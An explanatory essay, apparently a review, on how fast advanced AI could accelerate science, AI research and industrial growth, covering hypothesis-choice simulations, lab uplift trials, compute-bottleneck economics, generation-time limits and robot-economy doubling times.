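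An AI could shorten a research project by more than the time spent thinking, because thinking also determines which experiments are run. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and coming up with hypotheses takes 5% of a project's time, so doing both a hundred times faster would save less than 5%. That calculation is correct, but it assumes that the same experiments are still run. If nine in ten experiments lead nowhere and an AI could skip all of those, the laboratory work would take a tenth as long.

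### A simulation of better guesses

Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, simulated this advantage in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Each agent in the simulation has a pool of hypotheses to test one at a time. Some pay off, but many do not. Others become available only after the agent has confirmed earlier ones, much as a chemist has to make a compound before studying its reactions.

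An agent's intelligence is a single number, β, between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the hypothesis that will pay off most, and otherwise it picks at random. Every test takes the same time regardless of who runs it. If r is the share of hypotheses in the pool that pay off, an agent makes a useful choice with probability β + (1 − β)r. A cleverer agent with skill β₁ therefore finds its next useful hypothesis faster than one with skill β₂ by a factor of

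M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] ÷ [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r]

For β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.1 and r = 0.1, this gives

M = (0.9 + 0.01) ÷ (0.1 + 0.09) = 0.91 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 4.8

If every hypothesis were useful, M would be 1 and intelligence would make no difference. As useful hypotheses become rarer, the advantage grows, but it cannot exceed β₁ ÷ β₂, which is 9 here.

Luuk then ran each of six scenarios 100 times and recorded how long the agents took to find everything they could. A digital test takes 1 unit of time, and a physical test takes 100.

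| Scenario | Time at β = 0.1 | Time at β = 0.9 | Time with perfect choice | Speedup from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most facts known, no added duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most facts known, many duds | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital, few facts known | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with waits for permission | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical, few facts known | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
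| Physical, with waits for permission | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

The observed speedups run from 1.8 to 8.9, all below the ceiling of 9. Intelligence helped least when there were few bad ideas to avoid. In the harder scenarios, Luuk puts r at about 5%, and the formula then gives a speedup of only 6.2. The runs probably came closer to 9 because useful hypotheses became rarer as the agents used them up.

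Even an agent with perfect choice needed 902 units in the physical scenario, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk describes this as a hard floor on progress. But the simulation assumed that physical tests take 100 times longer, so the gap of about 96 times mostly reflects that assumption. The ceiling of 9 also depends on the chosen values of β, which nobody has measured for people or for a superintelligence. When Luuk compared the agent at β = 0.9 with one at 0.009, the ceiling was 100 and the observed speedup in the physical scenario was 55.

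If each physical test took a month, the weaker agent would need a little over seven years and the stronger one about ten months. Ten months is too long for a takeoff in days, but it is very fast compared with most research.

The floor depends on the rule that no agent can change how it tests. Suppose an agent needs nine physical tests, which take 900 units of time. If it could first spend 200 units developing a test that takes only 10, the whole job would take 290. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation leaves this out, and replies that a new method needs validation too. That is true, but the agent only has to validate the method once, and it saves time on every later test.

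Parallel tests would also lower the floor. Luuk's agents test one hypothesis at a time even when several are available, and each test settles only one. An agent that could test all the available hypotheses at once would have to wait only for the longest chain of tests in which each depends on the result of the one before. Luuk replies that parallel work cannot shorten a single long experiment or a sequence of dependent ones. This is Amodei's point about rounds, and it is a better argument than the simulation, which includes no parallel tests for comparison. The agents also cannot use a quick simulation to screen out bad ideas, so the model omits most of the ways to reduce waiting that Yudkowsky's side proposes.

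The agent with perfect choice always picks a hypothesis that will succeed, so it must already know the answers. It learns nothing from its nine or so tests, and the time they take is more like construction time. A real system would be unsure and would need some tests just to find out which of its ideas were wrong.

### What happened in laboratories

Current AI systems are not superintelligent, but trials with them can show where the delays are. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. They randomly assigned participants to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025.

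Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine finishers, the trial could not have detected a modest benefit. There were signs of a benefit in cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing. In that task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

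This result was poor given how well the models had done on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual and visual skills that people cannot learn from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

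Bad advice was probably another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. One step, choosing the right materials, needed no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group were counted as having got this right, but many of them had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but 21% of the 56. The 29 may have been the more careful participants, so the others might not have done as well with better advice. The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial could well show a larger benefit.

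In automated laboratories, machines do the physical work that a novice would otherwise do. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots and AI running experiments around the clock on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. A laboratory that is open 168 hours a week instead of about 40 can do roughly four times as much with the same equipment, as long as the machines keep running.

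Robots do not make each experiment shorter, though. In an early run, A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, attempted to make 58 new materials in 17 days, or three to four a day. Meyer, in *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, uses that run to show that the equipment has become the constraint, since heating in a furnace can't be rushed. More furnaces would allow more attempts per day, but the first result would arrive no sooner. Hall quotes James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, who says that automated laboratories can still handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

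AI is already producing ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Hall reports on a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also treats validation of AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science.

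A growing backlog of ideas would not have to slow progress if the AI could tell which were best, because the laboratory could test those first and ignore most of the rest. So far AI systems are not very good at this. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories, hid what the laboratory did next, and asked five AI agents to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed, but they rarely chose the right next experiment.

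LabBench comes closest to measuring Luuk's β, but only roughly. It scores agents against what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent that proposed a better experiment would lose marks.

### Fields that need no laboratory

Some research needs no physical test, so it avoids nearly all of this delay. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave AI agents 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems with checkable answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agents did the calculations accurately without human hints. But AI agents have not yet led a breakthrough in theoretical physics, and *TheoPhysEval* discusses possible reasons.

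The 50 problems were well-defined calculations that someone had already judged worth doing. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tested agents on 56 full research projects, which 42 physicists based on their own work. Each project requires an agent to review the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. The best of 26 AI setups passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%. The main weaknesses were loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, while gaps in physics knowledge mattered less.

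Laboratory delays cannot explain that low score, because the agents did all the work on computers. Poor judgement is slowing AI research even where tests are quick, and more intelligence should fix that kind of weakness. In biology, an AI with excellent judgement would run far fewer useless experiments, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow in the rest.

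## Economic models: can AI research speed up without more chips?

AI research happens mostly on computers. Researchers think of a change to the software, train an AI system with it, and keep the change if the system improves. If AI systems could do all of this work, each improvement would make them better at finding the next one, and progress could accelerate without additional hardware. This is called a software intelligence explosion.

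### How the loop would work

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if AI systems worked as well as experts and needed no more computing power than they do today. The chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on each research task of up to eight hours. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

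More researchers do not guarantee acceleration, because ideas get harder to find. Economists usually describe this with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general:

rate of improvement ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, for example how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of ability, and E is research effort. λ measures how much faster the work goes when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, doubling A also doubles E, since the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The percentage growth rate of A then rises over time if λ is greater than β.

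The usual measure of this is the ratio r = λ ÷ β. If r is 1, each doubling of research effort doubles software quality, and progress continues at a steady pace. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from the number of published papers and the past rate of software improvement. Their central estimates for three fields of AI were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% range was entirely above 1 only for language models, where it ran from about 1.1 to 3.2.

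Chan and colleagues averaged these results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

That schedule is probably too fast even if r is right. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but researchers who work at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months.

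### The compute objection

The calculation so far leaves out experiments. A thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips would each have a thousandth of the compute to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to labour and companies respond by using 2% more compute per worker, the elasticity is 2. The inputs replace each other easily when the elasticity is above 1, but each is of little use without the other when it is below 1.

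Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies a standard economic formula to the problem:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 today. The weight a reflects how much of the work depends on compute. The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1−ρ), so it is 1 when ρ = 0.

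Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is below zero, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the formula approaches

Y = a^(1/ρ)

Adding more researchers cannot raise the pace of progress above this ceiling. For a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's pace.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if a = 0.5 | Ceiling if a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
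| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | none | none |

Epoch AI had raised the objection using an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which is close to the third row. Davidson puts economists' estimates of ρ across the economy between −1.2 and −0.15.

The value of a makes a large difference to the ceiling, though Davidson uses 0.5 throughout and treats the exact value as less important. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. If a is also two-thirds, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6.

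### Davidson's replies

Davidson gives seven reasons to doubt that these figures apply to AI research. Two of them concern the quality of the evidence. Economists have trouble measuring ρ, and in most studies the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. These are good reasons to distrust the figures, but they don't show that the true ceiling is higher.

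Studies over longer periods find values of ρ closer to zero. A factory designed for 100 workers gains little from another 100 next year, but its owners can redesign it over decades. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise their research in days or weeks. They may be able to plan that quickly, but they might need experiments to find out which new ways of working succeed. Davidson adds that with enough artificial researchers, some could do the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads, so no ceiling is absolute. In practice this would worsen the shortage of computing, because the researchers also run on chips, and an AI system uses far more computing to reason through a multiplication than a chip uses to perform it directly.

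The economic studies also counted workers without measuring their ability. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. The median guess was six times, though eight guesses are weak evidence. Six is above the 5.7 ceiling for unlimited labour at ρ = −0.4, so either the guess is too high or the formula with that ρ does not fit AI research.

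Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, arguing that unlimited researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop failures early and tune every part of the software. A washing-machine factory offers few comparable ways to use extra workers. The examples are sensible, but nobody has measured their combined effect. Davidson's preferred range for ρ, between −0.2 and 0, rests mainly on the judgement that low ceilings are implausible.

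Another reply is that AI can improve in several ways, and only one of them has to avoid the shortage. AI systems might generate their own training data or improve the scaffold, which is the software around a finished model that gives it tools and instructions. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) expects the gains from an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold to run out quickly if the underlying model does not change. The reply holds only if at least one method takes little extra compute and keeps producing gains for a long time, and so far nobody has shown that such a method exists.

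Davidson's best argument is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments and twice as many artificial researchers. Both inputs double, so the output of the formula doubles whatever ρ is. The ceiling disappears, and the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1.

Sceptics answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that running more of them requires more chips. Davidson points out that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so such experiments have become scarcer, yet software progress has not slowed. This is strong evidence against the extreme version of the objection, in which nothing can make up for a missing large experiment. It does not rule out the milder version, because the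 number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and may have compensated.

Some evidence favours those who doubt that AI research can speed up without more chips. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reported in a guest post for Epoch AI that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that algorithms for the main stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. So a laboratory that ran only small experiments could miss many of the best ideas.

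Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, meaning at least a 100,000-fold improvement in software in under a year, at 10–40% despite the shortage of compute. At the usual estimate of threefold a year, software takes about ten and a half years to improve that much, so research would have to average more than ten times its present pace. With ρ = −0.2 and a = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour would barely achieve this, and if a were 2/3 instead, even unlimited labour would not be enough.

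Setting ρ to zero does not produce an explosion either. Research effort then has no ceiling, but if compute has a weight of two-thirds, doubling labour raises research effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this divides r by three, which puts all their central estimates below 1. A thousand times as much labour would still make research ten times faster at first, but progress would then slow down. Davidson's case therefore depends heavily on experiments needing less compute as software improves.

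### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of computing and researchers as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The data cover 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

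Two ways of measuring compute gave opposite answers. Counting raw compute gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. Counting experiments near the size of the largest training run gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

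The difference comes from whether the price rose or fell, which depends on the unit being counted. Suppose a unit of computing falls to half its old price while the largest training run grows tenfold. A full-sized experiment now costs five times as much. If a company spends a growing share of its budget on compute, an economist who counts units of computing would conclude that it is buying more of something that got cheaper, while one who counts full-sized experiments would conclude that it is paying more for something it cannot do without.

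The near-zero result also depends on a guess about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used to train its main models. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. That makes research compute nine times the training figure instead of a third of it, though the two estimates may define research differently. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably call the findings inconclusive.

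### Tests on a limited budget

In 2026 several groups tested AI agents on research tasks with limited computing power. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research projects on much faster chips, three times each. The papers it wrote did not consistently improve, and their average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The researchers concluded that the agent's poor experiment design was limiting its results.

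*MLS-Bench* (2026) gave five agents a fixed amount of computing and let them decide how to divide it between experiments of different sizes. They generally did worse this way than under a fixed plan. *TasteVal* (2026) is a purer test of the same skill, because one AI chooses the experiments and interprets the results while a separate agent writes all the code. The project gets 40 hours on a single H100 chip, to be used within 120 hours, so the main challenge is using the chip time well.

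*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that runs using more compute tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.55 across 312 runs, with each agent and model compared only with itself. The extra compute may not have caused the higher scores, because an agent whose search is going well may keep going and so use more compute.

Current agents waste much of their compute, so better judgement would let them achieve more with the same chips. That supports Davidson's view that a shortage of compute need not block the early part of an intelligence explosion. But these tests were tiny compared with the largest training runs, so we cannot tell from them whether large experiments become indispensable later.

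### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the question of how labour and compute combine. They ask how much more productive AI research becomes each time AI improves, and measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (gain in research productivity per point) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

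The estimated return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is about 6.5 in the model's units, so research productivity has to rise by at least 15% for every point on the index.

The best available figure is lower, at 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI coding tools had no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, and the 9% comes from compounding that gain over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high. METR (2026) mentions a different survey in which respondents reported about a twofold gain, which would be 4% per point, and urges caution with both.

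So software progress was probably not sustaining its own acceleration over that period. But the 9% is an average, and the gain per point seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out the gain passing 15% soon.

### Why growth would not run to infinity

If the schedule from Chan and colleagues continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Nobody expects that to happen. Ord explains that the formula gives this result because it treats improvement as continuous, when real improvement comes in steps, with each system trained, put to work, and used to build the next. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

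If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of steps fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite too. Growth to infinity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total:

- 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … years comes to 2 years, so infinitely many steps would fit.
- 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … years grows without limit, so they would not.

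Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops are very short, such as an agent rewriting its scaffold in seconds, but they cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can last three months or more, while the third doubling in their schedule takes only 2.6 months. From then on, each new training run would have to more than double software quality, or the gains would have to come from repeatedly improving an already trained model.

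This result is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose ability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of the current level. It then goes

1 → 2 → 6 → 42 → 1,806 → 3,263,442

With three-month generations, those five steps take 15 months. Growth never becomes infinite, but for anyone living through it the distinction would hardly matter.

Ord guesses that growth will speed up while AI takes over the research, settle into a fast but steady exponential once the generation time reaches its minimum, and level off near some ceiling. The height of that ceiling is very uncertain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* allows for 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of software gains after AI takes over AI research.

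### Software that outruns its hardware

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats AI progress rather like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that measures whether each gain leads to a larger one:

R = (boost to later research × share of it that survives testing and deployment) ÷ (rate at which research gets harder)

When R is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Extra money or computing can speed up the research within a cycle without changing R, but even with unlimited research speed, the growth rate of the gains cannot exceed ln R divided by the length of the cycle. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the gains double every six months at best.

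Burtsev then adds a hardware limit, assuming for illustration that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing capacity as human-level AI and that capacity grows 28% a year. In one scenario, software progress alone would take about 12 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the world starts that period with eight times the capacity that human-level AI needs, building the rest takes about ten years, so hardware causes no delay. If it starts with only twice the capacity that human-level AI needs, building the rest takes nearly 16 years, and hardware becomes the limiting factor.

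Growth of 28% a year is very slow by recent standards. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. At that rate, the 16-year wait falls to a little over three years, and the limit no longer matters in the 12-year scenario.

Computing capacity would still matter in a fast takeoff. Burtsev's quickest scenario goes from human level to superintelligence in under six months, and capacity would not double in that time at today's growth rate of 3.3 times a year. The world would need to start with nearly 60 times the computing that human-level AI requires, or software would have to sharply reduce the requirement along the way. Whether capacity can keep growing at today's rate depends on chip factories and power grids.

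### From AI research to the whole economy

Faster AI research does not necessarily make the economy grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help it do everything else. Narrow abilities could improve faster and faster while broad ones improve slowly, because AI can quickly check whether a program runs faster but not whether a business strategy works. Cunningham and colleagues note that the main reviews of the economics, by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek and by Charles Jones, largely set this distinction aside.

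Even broad abilities may have a limited effect if the economy has weak links, which are tasks that act as bottlenecks. The formula for AI research applies here too, with automated tasks in place of labour and all other tasks in place of compute. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and AI performs some tasks in unlimited amounts, output rises to

1 ÷ (share of spending on the tasks that remain)

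| Share of spending AI takes over | Size of the economy compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Raising the share of automated tasks from 90% to 95% doubles output, just as raising it from zero to 50% does. Growth stays fast only while AI keeps automating a large share of the remaining tasks, so the last few tasks have a large effect on output. The result is sensitive to the elasticity. If it were 0.83 instead of 0.5, automating half the economy would make output 32 times larger.

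AI research also has weak links. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates progress that makes AI cheaper to run from progress that lets it do tasks only people could do before. In a weak-link model, making AI cheaper eventually stops helping if some tasks still require people, and more capable AI is needed to take over those tasks. The paper deliberately leaves out experiments, so its results cannot settle the dispute about compute.

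Explosive growth is possible even with weak links. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson, Korinek and two other economists in which AI automates research on both software and hardware. In this model, growth can explode even though some tasks are hard to automate, as long as automation spreads fast enough. Nobody knows which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow everything else.

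There is little sign of such growth yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

A larger economy can also buy more chips, so the assumption that hardware stays fixed no longer holds. In the model from Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the separate feedback loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. Based on the 9% figure, the strength of the software loop is now a little under 0.6. If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, the loops through chip purchases would bring the total to 1 once each point on the capabilities index raised income by about 4%. That would be extraordinary for a national economy, but not for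 an AI company whose revenue triples in a year. However, the formula does not include the lead time for a chip factory.

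## Production accounts: how fast machines could build more machines

More money buys more AI chips only if somebody builds the factories to make them, and those factories need machines from other factories. If robots did all of this work, the speed of physical growth would depend on how long a complete set of mines, factories and power stations took to build a second set. If that time were short, there would be an industrial explosion, because the second set would help build the third and fourth.

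In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect an industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines, to start later than rapid progress in AI software and to go more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it is trained, but making millions of humanoid robots would take years even if somebody perfected one tomorrow.

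### From directed workers to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. People wear cameras and microphones, and the AI advises each of them and plans the work of whole firms. The essay multiplies three guesses about the gain in output:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (office staff moving to manual work) = 12

It rounds this to about tenfold, which is probably still too high. The factor of three compares an average firm with one near the top, and part of that gap comes from better equipment. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses lower figures in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In American statistics, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more out of the same inputs than an average plant. Binder attributes only a third of the spread between plants to things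 AI could plausibly fix, such as management. Existing machinery also limits what people can produce. American utilities already use about 73% of their capacity, so even with perfect direction the same plants could produce only 37% more.

The second stage is autonomous robot factories. A robot would probably not build another robot by itself. One factory would make motors, another would make the machines that wind the motors, and the network as a whole would copy itself. Forethought estimates how long this would take in two ways:

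- American manufacturers owned about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value that year, so they could produce the value of their own plant in about two years. (The essay says billions, which must be a slip.) Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
- A $100,000 robot that did six times the work of a labourer on $40,000 a year would earn back its price in five months. Building new factories for the robots would stretch the doubling time to between one and two years, and no longer paying human engineers would bring it back to about one.

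*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that robots could multiply faster than they pay for themselves, because outside investors would supply the money. The limit would then be how fast factories can build robots, so Forethought is right to give more weight to the first method. For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, while the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

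Growth would accelerate as robots became easier to make. Forethought guesses that the robot population would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the first three lasted a year each, the next three would last six months each, the three after that three months each, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into six years, which is impossible, so construction times or energy would have to limit growth at some point. Forethought estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots. That is a billion times the number made so far, but only 30 doublings away, and waste heat would become a problem well before then.

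Nanotechnology, the third stage, is by far the most speculative. It would use microscopic machines to build a very wide range of structures, and the case for its speed rests mostly on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but neither animal can make a computer or a power line. Davidson at first called the figures an upper bound on speed. In the comments on a forum copy of *The Industrial Explosion*, he agreed that the true limit could be faster, because engineers might outdo evolution, or slower, because a fruit fly may be too limited to rebuild an economy.

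### How Binder calculates the growth rate

Forethought's first method treats manufacturing as a single factory. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much electricity and ore go into each dollar of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points.

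The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. The idea is easiest to see with a single good that serves as both material and machinery. To make 100 tonnes a year, the economy uses up 40 tonnes as inputs and needs 70 tonnes of machinery, 6% of which wears out each year. After inputs, 60 tonnes are left. Replacing worn machinery takes 4.2 tonnes, and the remaining 55.8 go into new machinery. Per tonne of output, the growth rate is

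g = (1 − 0.4) ÷ 0.7 − 0.06 ≈ 0.80 per year

Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g, or 0.693 ÷ 0.80, which is about ten months.

If people consumed 80% of what was left after inputs, the growth rate would fall to 0.11 and doubling would take about six years. Consumption is one reason today's economies grow so slowly. Another is that a country with no spare workers gains little from more factories, since it has nobody to staff them, but robots could do that work.

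With many goods the calculation has the same form:

x = Ax + gBx + Dx

Here x lists the output of every industry. A gives the inputs each industry uses up, B the buildings and machines it needs, and D the replacements for those that wear out, all per dollar of output. The von Neumann growth rate is the only rate at which every industry can grow at the same pace with nothing left over, and no other mix of industries can sustain a faster one.

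Binder applies the equation to 2017 data on 398 American industries. The capital, including public roads and water systems, totals about $34 trillion. In the mix of output that grows fastest, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to nearly 20%. Shops, restaurants and most services almost disappear, because making more machines does not require them.

The table converts Binder's results into doubling times. Each row adds a cost to the row above.

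| Costs included | Machines run as they do now | Round-the-clock shifts, with normal stops | Machines never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and their computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining at twice the cost | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Waits for delivery and construction | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Part of output goes to consumers | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, since machines still have to cool down and cutting tools still wear out. The figures include no new technology beyond what is needed to replace workers. Results for other rich countries are similar. With free labour and today's working hours, the doubling time is about a year in France and 1.8 years in Germany.

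### The price of a robot

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 in mass production. If it works all 8,760 hours in a year, it does the work of roughly four people, who each work about 2,000 hours. If that labour costs $30 an hour, the robot does about $260,000 of work a year and repays its price in six weeks.

The robot price is a forecast, and the series puts current prices in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. A humanoid robot uses much the same parts as a car, and Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for around $13,500, while Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. The price has little effect on growth, because robot factories and data centres together make up only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing mix. If robots are ten times as expensive and need ten times as much computing, the economy in Binder's model still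 doubles in 18 months with round-the-clock shifts.

The test is less thorough for computing than for robot bodies. Binder assumes that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match a human brain. That figure comes from a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. The true figure could therefore be 100 times higher, well beyond what Binder tested. In reply to a reader, Binder accepted that growth could slow considerably if AI workers needed a thousand times more computing, but did not expect the slowdown to last long, because the cost of running AI keeps falling. Binder also makes a bigger assumption, that a $30,000 robot could do a skilled worker's job.

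### Ore, oil and electricity

Rapid growth would use up the best mineral deposits first. When ore contains half as much metal, mines have to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, so they need more equipment. Binder estimates how much more equipment mines would need per tonne of metal if the economy grew to several times its present size with no new technology.

| Metal | Economy 2 times larger | 5 times larger | 10 times larger |
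|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 times the equipment | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
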